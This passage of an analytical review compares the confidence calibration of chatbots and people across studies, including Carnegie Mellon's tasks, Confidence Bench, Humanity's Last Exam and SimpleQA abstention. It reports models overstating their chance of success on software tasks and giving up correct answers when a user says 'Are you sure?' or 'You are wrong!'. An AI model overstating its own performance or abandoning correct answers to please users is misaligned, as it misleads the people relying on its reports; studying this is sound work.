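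| People | 13.10 | 12.87 | 12.38 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| ChatGPT | 13.23 | 16.07 | 12.50 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| Gemini | 10.03 | 14.40 | 0.93 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| **Trivia (of 22)** | | | | | |
| People | 11.15 | 9.69 | 11.52 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT | 17.14 | 17.21 | 13.81 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| Gemini | 14.76 | 16.47 | 9.82 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
| Claude Sonnet | 14.11 | 15.06 | 16.16 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| Claude Haiku | 14.76 | 13.69 | 13.16 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
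| **University facts (of 30)** | | | | | |
| People | 17.96 | 16.72 | 15.45 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 22.69 | 22.92 | 16.30 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| Gemini | 17.75 | 20.24 | 16.68 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | 18.94 | 20.26 | 19.28 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | 18.04 | 17.48 | 14.10 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

Gemini overestimated its score at first, then raised its estimate on all three tasks. It recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, yet raised its estimate from about 10 to more than 14. ChatGPT did something similar on the sketches, but its estimates barely changed on the other two tasks. Its average error on the university questions grew by only a quarter of a question.

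The Claude models behaved differently. Haiku lowered its estimate on both of its tasks, and its average error shrank on both. Sonnet underestimated its trivia score before and after the task, but its second estimate was higher and therefore closer. On the university questions, it went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

People lowered their estimates every time, but this didn't always make them more accurate. Their average error clearly fell on the sketches, but the improvement on the university questions was only marginally significant. On trivia, their original estimate had been about right, and they lowered it to fewer than the 11 correct answers they would average by flipping a coin.

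### How the press told it

In the university's press release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel wrote that "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations". Haiku's results contradict this. Bittel mentioned that Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the other chatbots, but used Gemini's sketches as the main example. Simmons's headline, *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, generalized further, although Sonnet had underestimated itself on trivia.

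The claim seems to date from before the researchers had tested any Claude model. In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, a conference poster about the first three tasks, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie concluded that chatbots' confidence judgments, unlike people's, become less accurate after a task. Only the sketch task had asked for estimates both before and after, so that conclusion was based on two chatbots and one game. The later paper says more cautiously that chatbots "largely fail to learn from their experiences" and notes that Haiku diverges from this pattern.

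Axios' *AI is overconfident even when wrong, says report* said there was a good chance AI was "lying to you". Lying requires knowing that a statement is false, and the researchers didn't test whether the chatbots knew their answers were wrong. The two prediction tasks produced some of the chatbots' best-calibrated estimates of their overall scores, although Axios reported Cash's view that chatbots struggle to predict outcomes. ChatGPT estimated that it would get 67.1% of football games right and got 66.4%, while Gemini's average estimate and average score for the Oscars were both 6.13 out of nine.

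### A steady estimate and a changing score

Each chatbot's later estimates changed little from task to task. ChatGPT estimated that it had got 80% of the sketches, 78% of the trivia questions and 76% of the university questions right. Its scores were about 63%, 63% and 54%. Gemini's later estimates were 72%, 75% and 67%, while its scores ranged from 5% to 56%. People's estimates varied more, at 64%, 44% and 56%.

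Sonnet's later estimate was about 68% on both of its tasks. The model got 73% right on trivia, which made it underconfident, and 64% right on the university questions, which made it overconfident. Its underconfidence on trivia may therefore have had little to do with how well it judged that task. Gemini's extreme overconfidence on the sketches could likewise reflect a typical estimate combined with a very low score.

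*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* supports this reading. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on questions of varying difficulty, and found that their confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. A chatbot whose confidence hardly changes with difficulty can look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. But the Carnegie Mellon study gave each chatbot only two or three tasks, too few to establish that the choice of questions had this effect there.

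### Were chatbots better calibrated than people?

Cash and colleagues found the chatbots slightly better calibrated than people overall. They compared the average miss 24 times, counting forecasts and later estimates separately. The chatbots did better in 13 comparisons, about as well in four and worse in seven. Two of the 13 were only marginally significant.

The chatbots' advantage over people comes entirely from the Claude models, which did better in all eight of their comparisons. ChatGPT and Gemini did better than people in five of their 16 comparisons and worse in seven.

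The average miss also includes errors that cancel out across people. On trivia, people's forecasts averaged 11.15 and their scores 11.52, so as a group they were almost unbiased. But individuals were off by 3.51 questions on average. ChatGPT's average miss was about the same, at 3.39, because nearly every run overestimated by a similar amount. The paper counts this comparison as a tie, although ChatGPT was strongly overconfident and people on average were not.

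On the university questions, Haiku's forecast was 3.94 questions too high on average, and people's was 2.51 too high. Haiku still counts as better calibrated by average miss because its runs varied less. In five of the 13 comparisons that favored a chatbot, the chatbot's average estimate was clearly further from its average score than people's was from theirs. The average miss is a sensible measure of how far to trust one person's or chat's estimate, but a poor guide to which group is more overconfident.

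### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The confidence ratings for individual answers show how well participants could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC both by pooling all the answers from a group and by averaging the values for each participant. Each cell below gives the pooled value followed by the average.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
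|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.62 | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.58 / 0.63 | – | – |
| Sketches | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.83 | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.57 |
| University facts | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.53 |

In the paper's 28 comparisons, the chatbots did better than people in ten, about as well in 14 and worse in four. Each pairing of a chatbot with people is counted twice, once for each method, and the results differ by method. The chatbots did better in six comparisons and worse in none with pooled answers, but better in four and worse in four with the averages.

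Pooling probably puts people at a disadvantage. One person may write 70% for a strong hunch while another writes it for a near guess, and pooling compares the first person's right answers with the second person's wrong ones. Runs of a single chatbot probably use the scale more consistently. The researchers still treated the averages as secondary because each participant answered too few questions for a reliable individual value.

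Most values are low for both people and chatbots, and the last two tasks made high values unlikely. People got 52% right on both the two-way trivia questions and the university questions, barely better than chance. If nearly every answer is a guess, confidence can't do much to separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones.

Calibration and discrimination also did not always go together. Gemini overestimated its sketch score more than tenfold, yet its confidence was usually higher on the few sketches it got right than on the others, with a pooled AUROC of 0.74, based on about 28 right answers in 600. On the university questions, Sonnet estimated its total more accurately than any other group did, but its confidence in individual answers was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52.

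### The missing feeling of difficulty

Cash and colleagues explain the before-and-after results with a theory from the psychologist Asher Koriat, who described three things people can base their confidence on: the task itself, such as whether a word is hard to memorize; the conditions, such as a word's position in a list; and how the work feels, such as whether an answer came easily. Cash and colleagues argue that chatbots could learn about the difficulty of tasks from text, but almost certainly have no feelings of ease or effort to consult.

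This would explain why people's estimates improved after the sketches while ChatGPT's and Gemini's got worse. It doesn't explain why Haiku, which presumably lacks those feelings too, improved twice, or why people didn't improve on trivia. According to the paper, Haiku needs further study.

Kumaran and colleagues' comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence suggests that a chatbot could also have a useful signal of its accuracy and fail to use it. On the sketches, ChatGPT's average confidence for each word correlated at 0.88 with people's. ChatGPT and people rated much the same drawings as hard, but ChatGPT's estimate of the total still rose.

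By the end of the task, the chat also contained all of ChatGPT's answers and the confidence it had stated for each. If ChatGPT based its final estimate on those numbers, any overconfidence in them would carry over. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT may also have been more confident because the answers were its own. In that study, models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from a user, whether or not the answers were right. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence, but nobody has tried this on the Carnegie Mellon tasks.

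The study can't show whether training made the chatbots overconfident, because the researchers tested only finished products, with no base models or versions trained with a different reward for comparison. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes two possible reasons why chatbots fail to express uncertainty. They may not detect their errors, or training to please people may keep them from expressing uncertainty they do detect. Either could produce the Carnegie Mellon results. Cash and colleagues also mention the possibility that chatbots merely repeat the kinds of confidence judgments people make in the training text. In that case, text prediction would produce overconfidence before any rater or grader scored the chatbots' answers.

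### Later before-and-after tests

A literature search in October 2026 found related tests but no repeat of the five tasks with 2026 models. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence on individual questions, before and after answering each one. The later number was usually better. On mathematics, Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79 and its ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but there was little change on factual questions. This doesn't contradict the Carnegie Mellon results, since checking one worked solution differs from estimating a total over 20 or 30 answers.

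The results for logic puzzles are less certain. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) reports that Sonnet's ECE on logic rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after it answered, whereas the earlier paper reports a fall from 0.34 to 0.27. The two papers describe different sets of questions, yet 22 of the 24 comparable ECE and AUROC figures agree to two decimal places. In the later paper, Kale also capped responses at 450 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short.

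Sonnet's good results at Carnegie Mellon don't carry over to longer software tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten OpenAI and Claude models repair software and estimate their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

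Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from results, which Cash and colleagues could not do because they gave no feedback during the main tasks. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and told the model the outcome after each attempt. They chose tasks so that a model would succeed half the time, but every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50% at the ninth contract. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did accept fewer contracts over time and earned more, so feedback improved their decisions more than their stated confidence.

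In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 software tasks and had separate copies of the same models estimate the chance of success. After reviewing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, against a true success rate of 35%; Gemini 3 Pro gave 77%, against 22%; and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61%, against 27%. Estimates made partway through fell as the work went on, but about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. A drop in confidence after experience therefore does not by itself show that a model has recognized its mistakes.

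### Did newer versions do better?

Cash and colleagues write that "technological advances seemingly have not improved the metacognitive capacities" of the chatbots they studied. Their data cover about 17 months (Bittel's release says two years) and several generations of each product. But they used a new task each time, so they can't separate the effect of a better model from that of a harder test.

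The task alone can make a large difference to how accurately a model forecasts its own score. The same version of Gemini, 1.5 Flash, made forecasts that were off by an average of 46% of the items on the sketch task and 22% on the trivia task.

Between the trivia and the university questions, the researchers switched to newer versions of Gemini and Sonnet but kept ChatGPT-4o and Haiku 3.5. The average forecast error fell from 22% to 5% of the questions for Gemini and from 10% to 4% for Sonnet. It rose for the two unchanged models, from 15% to 21% for ChatGPT and from 11% to 13% for Haiku. Although the newer versions' smaller errors appear to contradict the remark, Sonnet's error shrank because its score dropped from 73% to 64% while its forecast hardly moved, from 64% to 63%. Pooled AUROC also fell for both Gemini and Sonnet, so their discrimination did not improve.

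The number of runs makes the results look more certain than they are. As Cash and colleagues acknowledge, conversations with one chatbot are not independent in the way different people are. ChatGPT's later trivia estimates had a standard deviation of 0.66 questions, compared with 3.78 for people. A hundred runs show precisely how ChatGPT handled those 22 questions, but they add little evidence about how it would handle others. The football and Oscars tasks had too few runs, with no more than 15 per chatbot. On the Oscars, ChatGPT overestimated its score by about as much as people did, but the overestimate was statistically significant only for people.

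The study tested only free versions, which further limits the remark. That made sense for a study of what ordinary users see, but it left out the paid models of the time, so the results can't show whether the best available models were improving. A fair test would give old and new models the same questions and score them the same way.

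## Stated confidence tested across model generations

Some early tests used medical exams to compare older and newer models on the same questions. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam in 2024. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Typical confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%.

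For each model, the researchers found the confidence cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how many right and wrong answers were above each model's cutoff for three generations of OpenAI models.

| Model | Right answers above cutoff | Wrong answers above cutoff | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 91% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
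| GPT-4 | 70% | 51% | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 26% | 0.70 | 0.87 |

GPT-3.5's stated confidence was almost useless for telling which answers were right, since nearly all its wrong answers had the same very high scores as its right ones. Each later model did better, and across all nine models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better as accuracy rose.

Calibration error also fell, from over 30% for GPT-3.5 to under 10% for GPT-4o, but this is weaker evidence of progress because GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o would have been close to calibrated even if it had stated 90% confidence every time.

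For *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* (2025), Xu, Cong and colleagues had four chatbots rate their confidence from 1 to 10 on 237 nursing questions in March 2025. They report that high ratings often didn't match accuracy for most of the chatbots. This was true even of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which got more than 83% of the questions right, though the mismatch for Gemini only just reached statistical significance.

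### The same 200 questions for 15 models

*Confidence Bench* compares more recent model versions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so they couldn't end up in training data. The questions are split evenly among spatial puzzles, multi-step arithmetic, recall of exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. One question in the last group is about the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day.

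Each of the 15 models answered every question three times and stated the probability that its answer was right. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

The table compares versions within five product lines. The last column gives the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. For accuracy a, that score is a(1 − a), the middle term in the earlier breakdown of the Brier score. If the model's actual score is lower, its stated confidence predicted which answers were correct better than its overall accuracy would have.

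| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
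| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Every new version of Opus, Sonnet and Gemini Pro had a lower Brier score than the one before. Higher accuracy explains part of the improvement. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, the Brier score fell by 0.110 and the value in the last column fell by 0.069, so accuracy accounts for nearly two-thirds of the improvement. It accounts for a little over two-fifths of the improvement from Opus 4.1 to 4.6 and less than a third from Sonnet 4 to 4.6.

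The clearest improvement that accuracy can't explain came between the last two Sonnet models. Sonnet 4.6 got slightly fewer questions right than Sonnet 4.5, yet its Brier score fell from 0.183 to 0.145 and its ECE from 0.110 to 0.096. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy as Sonnet 4.6 but twice the ECE, so models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration.

Opus 4.5 shows that a model's Brier score can improve without better calibration. Its score was 0.042 lower than Opus 4.1's, but 0.030 of that came from higher accuracy, and its ECE was 0.017 higher. That ECE difference is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across Opus 4.1's three runs (0.013), so calibration may not have changed. Opus 4.6 then halved the ECE with hardly any gain in accuracy. It was underconfident on all four kinds of question, whereas chatbots are usually criticized for overconfidence.

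Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst of the 15 models, despite being one of Google's newest in the test. It would have had a much lower Brier score if it had stated 55% confidence every time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite it as evidence that newer models are not always better calibrated. They are right that newer models are not always better, but Flash-Lite's poor result could come from its size. It is a small, cheap model, and the test included no earlier Flash-Lite for comparison. In both the Claude and Gemini families, the larger models of each generation had lower Brier scores.

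Scores also vary with the amount of reasoning. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and found Brier scores of 0.141 at the lowest level, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at the highest. Some of the apparent progress between two versions of a product could therefore come from different reasoning settings. The test included no earlier or later OpenAI flagship, so it can't show whether OpenAI's models improved.

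### What the mix of questions rewards

A model can do well on *Confidence Bench* by recognizing the kind of question. The arithmetic was easy for nearly all the models, and the color of the kiosk was impossible to work out. A model that stated 100% on arithmetic and 25% on unknowable facts would score well on both without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within either group. Recognizing an unanswerable question is useful, but it is easier than spotting an error among questions that all look alike. The Carnegie Mellon trivia and university questions were closer to this harder task, and most AUROC values there were below 0.65.

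The prompt also helped by defining 25 as a random guess among the four options, and many models gave exactly that number on the unknowable questions. But the high-performing models got far more than a quarter of these questions right, so they were underconfident on them. The volunteer got 28% right, close to chance. The models may have picked up some pattern in how the options were written, though ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't explain the difference.

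Some models refused to answer, usually because a question asked for words from a copyrighted book. The researchers counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which can help a model that would otherwise have given a confident wrong answer. This rule makes little difference to the Claude and Gemini Pro comparisons, where refusals were rare, but GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time.

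A single volunteer can't represent people in general. The three runs also show how much a model's answers vary on these 200 questions, but not how much its score would change with a different 200, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

### An exam repeated over time

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects, and its leaderboard has reported calibration alongside accuracy for successive models. Scale Labs asks each model for its confidence and calculates a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

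RMS error = √[ Σₘ (nₘ / N) · (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)² ]

This differs from ECE in squaring the gap in each bin before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight.

The table combines Scale AI's figures for February 2026 and May 2026, taken from two copies of Wikipedia's article on the exam. The first four models came out between late 2024 and mid-2025, and the rest are newer.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Accuracy plus error |
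|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 82% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |

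Calibration error has fallen from about 80% in the older models to between 38% and 51% in most of the newer ones, but accuracy has risen by a similar amount. The last column shows the sum of accuracy and RMS calibration error. This sum is the highest average confidence a model could have stated, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the RMS gap. It was between 82% and 89% for the older models and between 80% and 97% for the newer ones.

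The figures could therefore simply mean that the models kept stating about the same confidence while getting more answers right. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points and calibration error fell by 11. From Opus 4.6 to 4.7, neither changed much. Accuracy was 35 points higher for Meta's Muse Spark than for Llama 4 Maverick, and calibration error was 33 points lower. The column gives only an upper limit, so it could miss a modest fall in average confidence. Still, these results are much weaker evidence of better self-assessment than the fall in calibration error suggests.

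Errors in the answer key make the newer models look worse than they are. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly confirmed this. A model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong, and this affects strong models more because they are more likely to have the correct answer.

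### Older and newer models as judges

Accuracy can't explain differences in calibration between old and new models if they are about equally accurate. This was nearly the case in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), which tested ten flagship models on 2,700 pairs of a source text and a claim, covering news summaries, meeting notes and other material. For each pair, the models judged whether the text supported the claim and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

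The five older models were GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The five newer ones were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hsiao calls the groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both came out in 2025, so the dividing line is around the middle of that year.

Hsiao compared two prompts. The plain one explained what each range of confidence meant, with 95 to 100 reserved for answers that were "trivially obvious". The richer one also warned the model, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations", and told it to look for reasons it might be wrong. Before giving a verdict, the model was asked to argue that the claim was supported and then that it wasn't.

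The study used three main measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. The calibration error is a form of ECE whose bins each contain the same number of answers. Spread describes how evenly a judge uses the whole probability scale, once its verdict and confidence have become a probability that the claim is supported. If q_b is the share of these probabilities in bin b, out of B bins of equal width,

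spread = (1 / √B) Σ √q_b

Spread is 100% if every bin has the same share of the probabilities. With ten bins, it is 32% if all the probabilities are in one bin. The table gives the average spread for each group.

| Models and prompt | Balanced accuracy | Calibration error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, plain | 81.1% | 11.3% | 57% |
| Newer, plain | 81.9% | 11.0% | 69% |
| Older, richer | 79.4% | 6.7% | 79% |
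| Newer, richer | 82.5% | 7.9% | 81% |

With the plain prompt, the newer models were no better calibrated than the older ones, though they used more of the scale. The richer prompt reduced calibration error in both groups, slightly more in the older one. The groups differed mainly in accuracy. The older models lost almost two points of balanced accuracy under the richer prompt, while the newer ones gained slightly. Hsiao repeated the test on six of the models, using almost entirely different examples, and found the same pattern.

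The groups of models therefore differed in how well they handled a demanding prompt. That matters to someone building an automated judge, but it isn't evidence that newer models have better-calibrated confidence without such prompting.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. By itself, the warning lowered calibration error by 4.5 points in the older models and 3.6 in the newer ones, while the debate by itself hardly changed the error. A few sentences of instructions affected calibration much more than the model's generation did. The warning helped because these models were overconfident. The same wording might worsen the calibration of a model that was already underconfident, as Opus 4.6 was on *Confidence Bench*.

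The results for Claude Sonnet also conflict with those from *Confidence Bench*. When Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6 acted as judges with the plain prompt, their calibration error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 9.1% to 10.2%, while their ECE on *Confidence Bench* fell from 0.169 to 0.096. Sonnet's balanced accuracy as a judge stayed at about 81%, so its calibration would not have changed if its confidence had also stayed the same. Only the Gemini Pro line improved on both tests, so progress on one kind of question evidently does not always carry over to another.

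Hsiao found clearer progress in how OpenAI's models ranked summaries. Experts had rated 17 summaries of each of 100 documents, and Hsiao compared their ratings with scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated confidence agreed more closely with the experts in each later model, while the agreement of a rival score based on token probabilities rose and fell. Because the test measured ranking, the result suggests better discrimination rather than better calibration. It also rests on only four models. For the last two, OpenAI revealed the probabilities of only 5 alternative tokens, down from 20, which may have affected the rival score.

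### Confidence at the right level but without information

A model can stop being overconfident without getting better at telling which of its answers are wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) describes a possible case. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 wrote short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence.

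The task was designed to mislead, as the 17-year-old had written the most formal and cautious answer and the 45-year-old had written about season tickets for ice hockey. The table gives accuracy and average confidence for the plain prompt, where chance accuracy is 33%. The correlation between confidence and correctness covers the plain prompt and three variations of it. A positive correlation means confidence tended to be higher on right answers.

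| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

GPT-4o was overconfident by about 60 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about two years later, was overconfident by only one point. But GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no detectable relationship to whether its answers were right. For Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, higher confidence was associated with wrong answers. Only Claude Fable 5 showed a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was weak.

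Even the close match between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy may be partly luck. When Lee added a sentence reminding the model that writers adapt their style to their readers, its accuracy rose to 84%, while its confidence averaged 62% across all four prompts. In the Carnegie Mellon results, chatbots' estimates similarly changed less than their scores from one task to the next.

Lee presents the work as a case study, and it can't support general claims about these models. Lee repeated three short texts hundreds of times, so one text that misled a model every time could account for most of a negative correlation. The study had no human comparison, and people might well make the same mistake. It does show that newer models can still be badly overconfident, since DeepSeek V4 stated 88% confidence on average while doing no better than chance.

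Lee's study covers the newest models of any of these tests, but none of the tests includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Separate results for those three may exist.

Moran and Whiting provide broader evidence on discrimination. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer yes or no when asked if they could solve each problem in six question sets. They wanted to know whether a model's answer reflects its own abilities or just a general sense of which questions are hard.

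Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs. If one model predicts that it can solve a problem and another predicts that it can't, the first should be more likely to solve it. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if there is no such relationship and 1 if it is perfect. The average was 0.037 on factual questions from the SQuAD dataset and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small correlations disappeared when they compared only models with similar accuracy.

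An easier mathematics set was an exception, with an average of 0.072, but the reasoning models had often solved the problem before answering the question about their ability, so their stated confidence reflected the result of an attempt. This difference may not matter to users, but stating confidence then took as much computation as answering.

Moran and Whiting also asked individual models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers to predict whether the model would succeed. In six of seven cases, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than that model's own answers did. Most of the models in this part of the study were old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku.

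The study doesn't compare generations, and a yes or no conveys less than a percentage, so it doesn't contradict the progress on *Confidence Bench*, where the models stated their confidence along with an answer. But it suggests another explanation for that progress. Newer models may be better at judging which questions are generally hard without knowing any more about their own particular weaknesses.

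### Answers under challenge

Users can also test a chatbot's confidence by questioning its answer. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics problems. They tried three separate follow-ups to each answer: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!", and a request for a confidence from 1 to 100. The table shows how many answers were right at each point.

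| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 replaced 72 right answers with wrong ones after the question "Are you sure?" and 30 after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 9 right answers after the question and 93 after the contradiction. Neither challenge gave the models any new information about the problem.

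Saadat and Nemzer also calculated a calibration score by adding the stated confidence for every right answer and subtracting it for every wrong one. Gemini had the best score, at 13,795. But the score depends heavily on accuracy, and Gemini would have scored 13,800 by stating a confidence of 100 every time. The score also favors extreme confidence, as Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward does, so it isn't a proper scoring rule.

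GPT-5.2's total of 8,543 nevertheless implies that its average confidence was at least 29 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If it had stated 100 on all 133 right answers, it would have needed an average of 71 on its 67 wrong ones to reach that total, and lower confidence on the right answers would make the gap larger. The same calculation gives a gap of at least 24 points for Sonnet 4.5. Both models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree on these problems, yet both gave up most of their right answers under one of the two challenges.

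Saadat and Nemzer suspect that training on human ratings taught the models to defer to users, because raters may prefer an apology to an argument. Their experiment can't test this, since it didn't include versions of the models without that training. It also didn't include older versions, so it doesn't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

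## When chatbots decline to answer, in tests and in use

Most of the tests so far asked a model to give its confidence as a number. People who ask a chatbot who won a prize or when a rule changed don't see that number, only whether the chatbot answers and in what tone. Even a badly calibrated model could do little harm if it declined the questions it would have answered wrongly. Abstention therefore has to be measured separately from calibration, by counting right answers, wrong answers and declined questions.

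### Similar accuracy, very different errors

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it published such a count using SimpleQA, its own set of several thousand short factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reprinted the results for two small reasoning models. The last row of the table can be calculated from the others.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
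| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Right, among answers given | 24% | 46% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the older model first, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts λ, the older model averages 0.24 − 0.75λ and the newer one 0.22 − 0.26λ. The newer model then ranks first once λ is above about 0.04, meaning that a wrong answer does more than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

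The newer model also chose well which questions to decline. Suppose it knew about as much as o4-mini and would have got 24% right by answering everything. If it had declined half the questions at random, it would have got about 12% right. It got 22%, so most of the questions it declined were ones it would have missed. The model showed this discrimination through its behavior rather than by stating a percentage. Still, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

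OpenAI picked this pair as an illustration, and its larger models changed much less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5-thinking got 55% of the SimpleQA questions right and 40% wrong, while its predecessor o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong. Abstention rose from almost zero to about 5%. Two models that OpenAI released together under the GPT-5 name thus differed tenfold in how often they declined to answer, which suggests that a model's generation alone is a poor predictor of how often it declines.

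The system card also reports a test with web browsing on, using prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. The share of factual claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5-thinking than for o3. These are the developer's own figures, and a language model did the grading. Better searching, wider knowledge or more caution could explain the drop.

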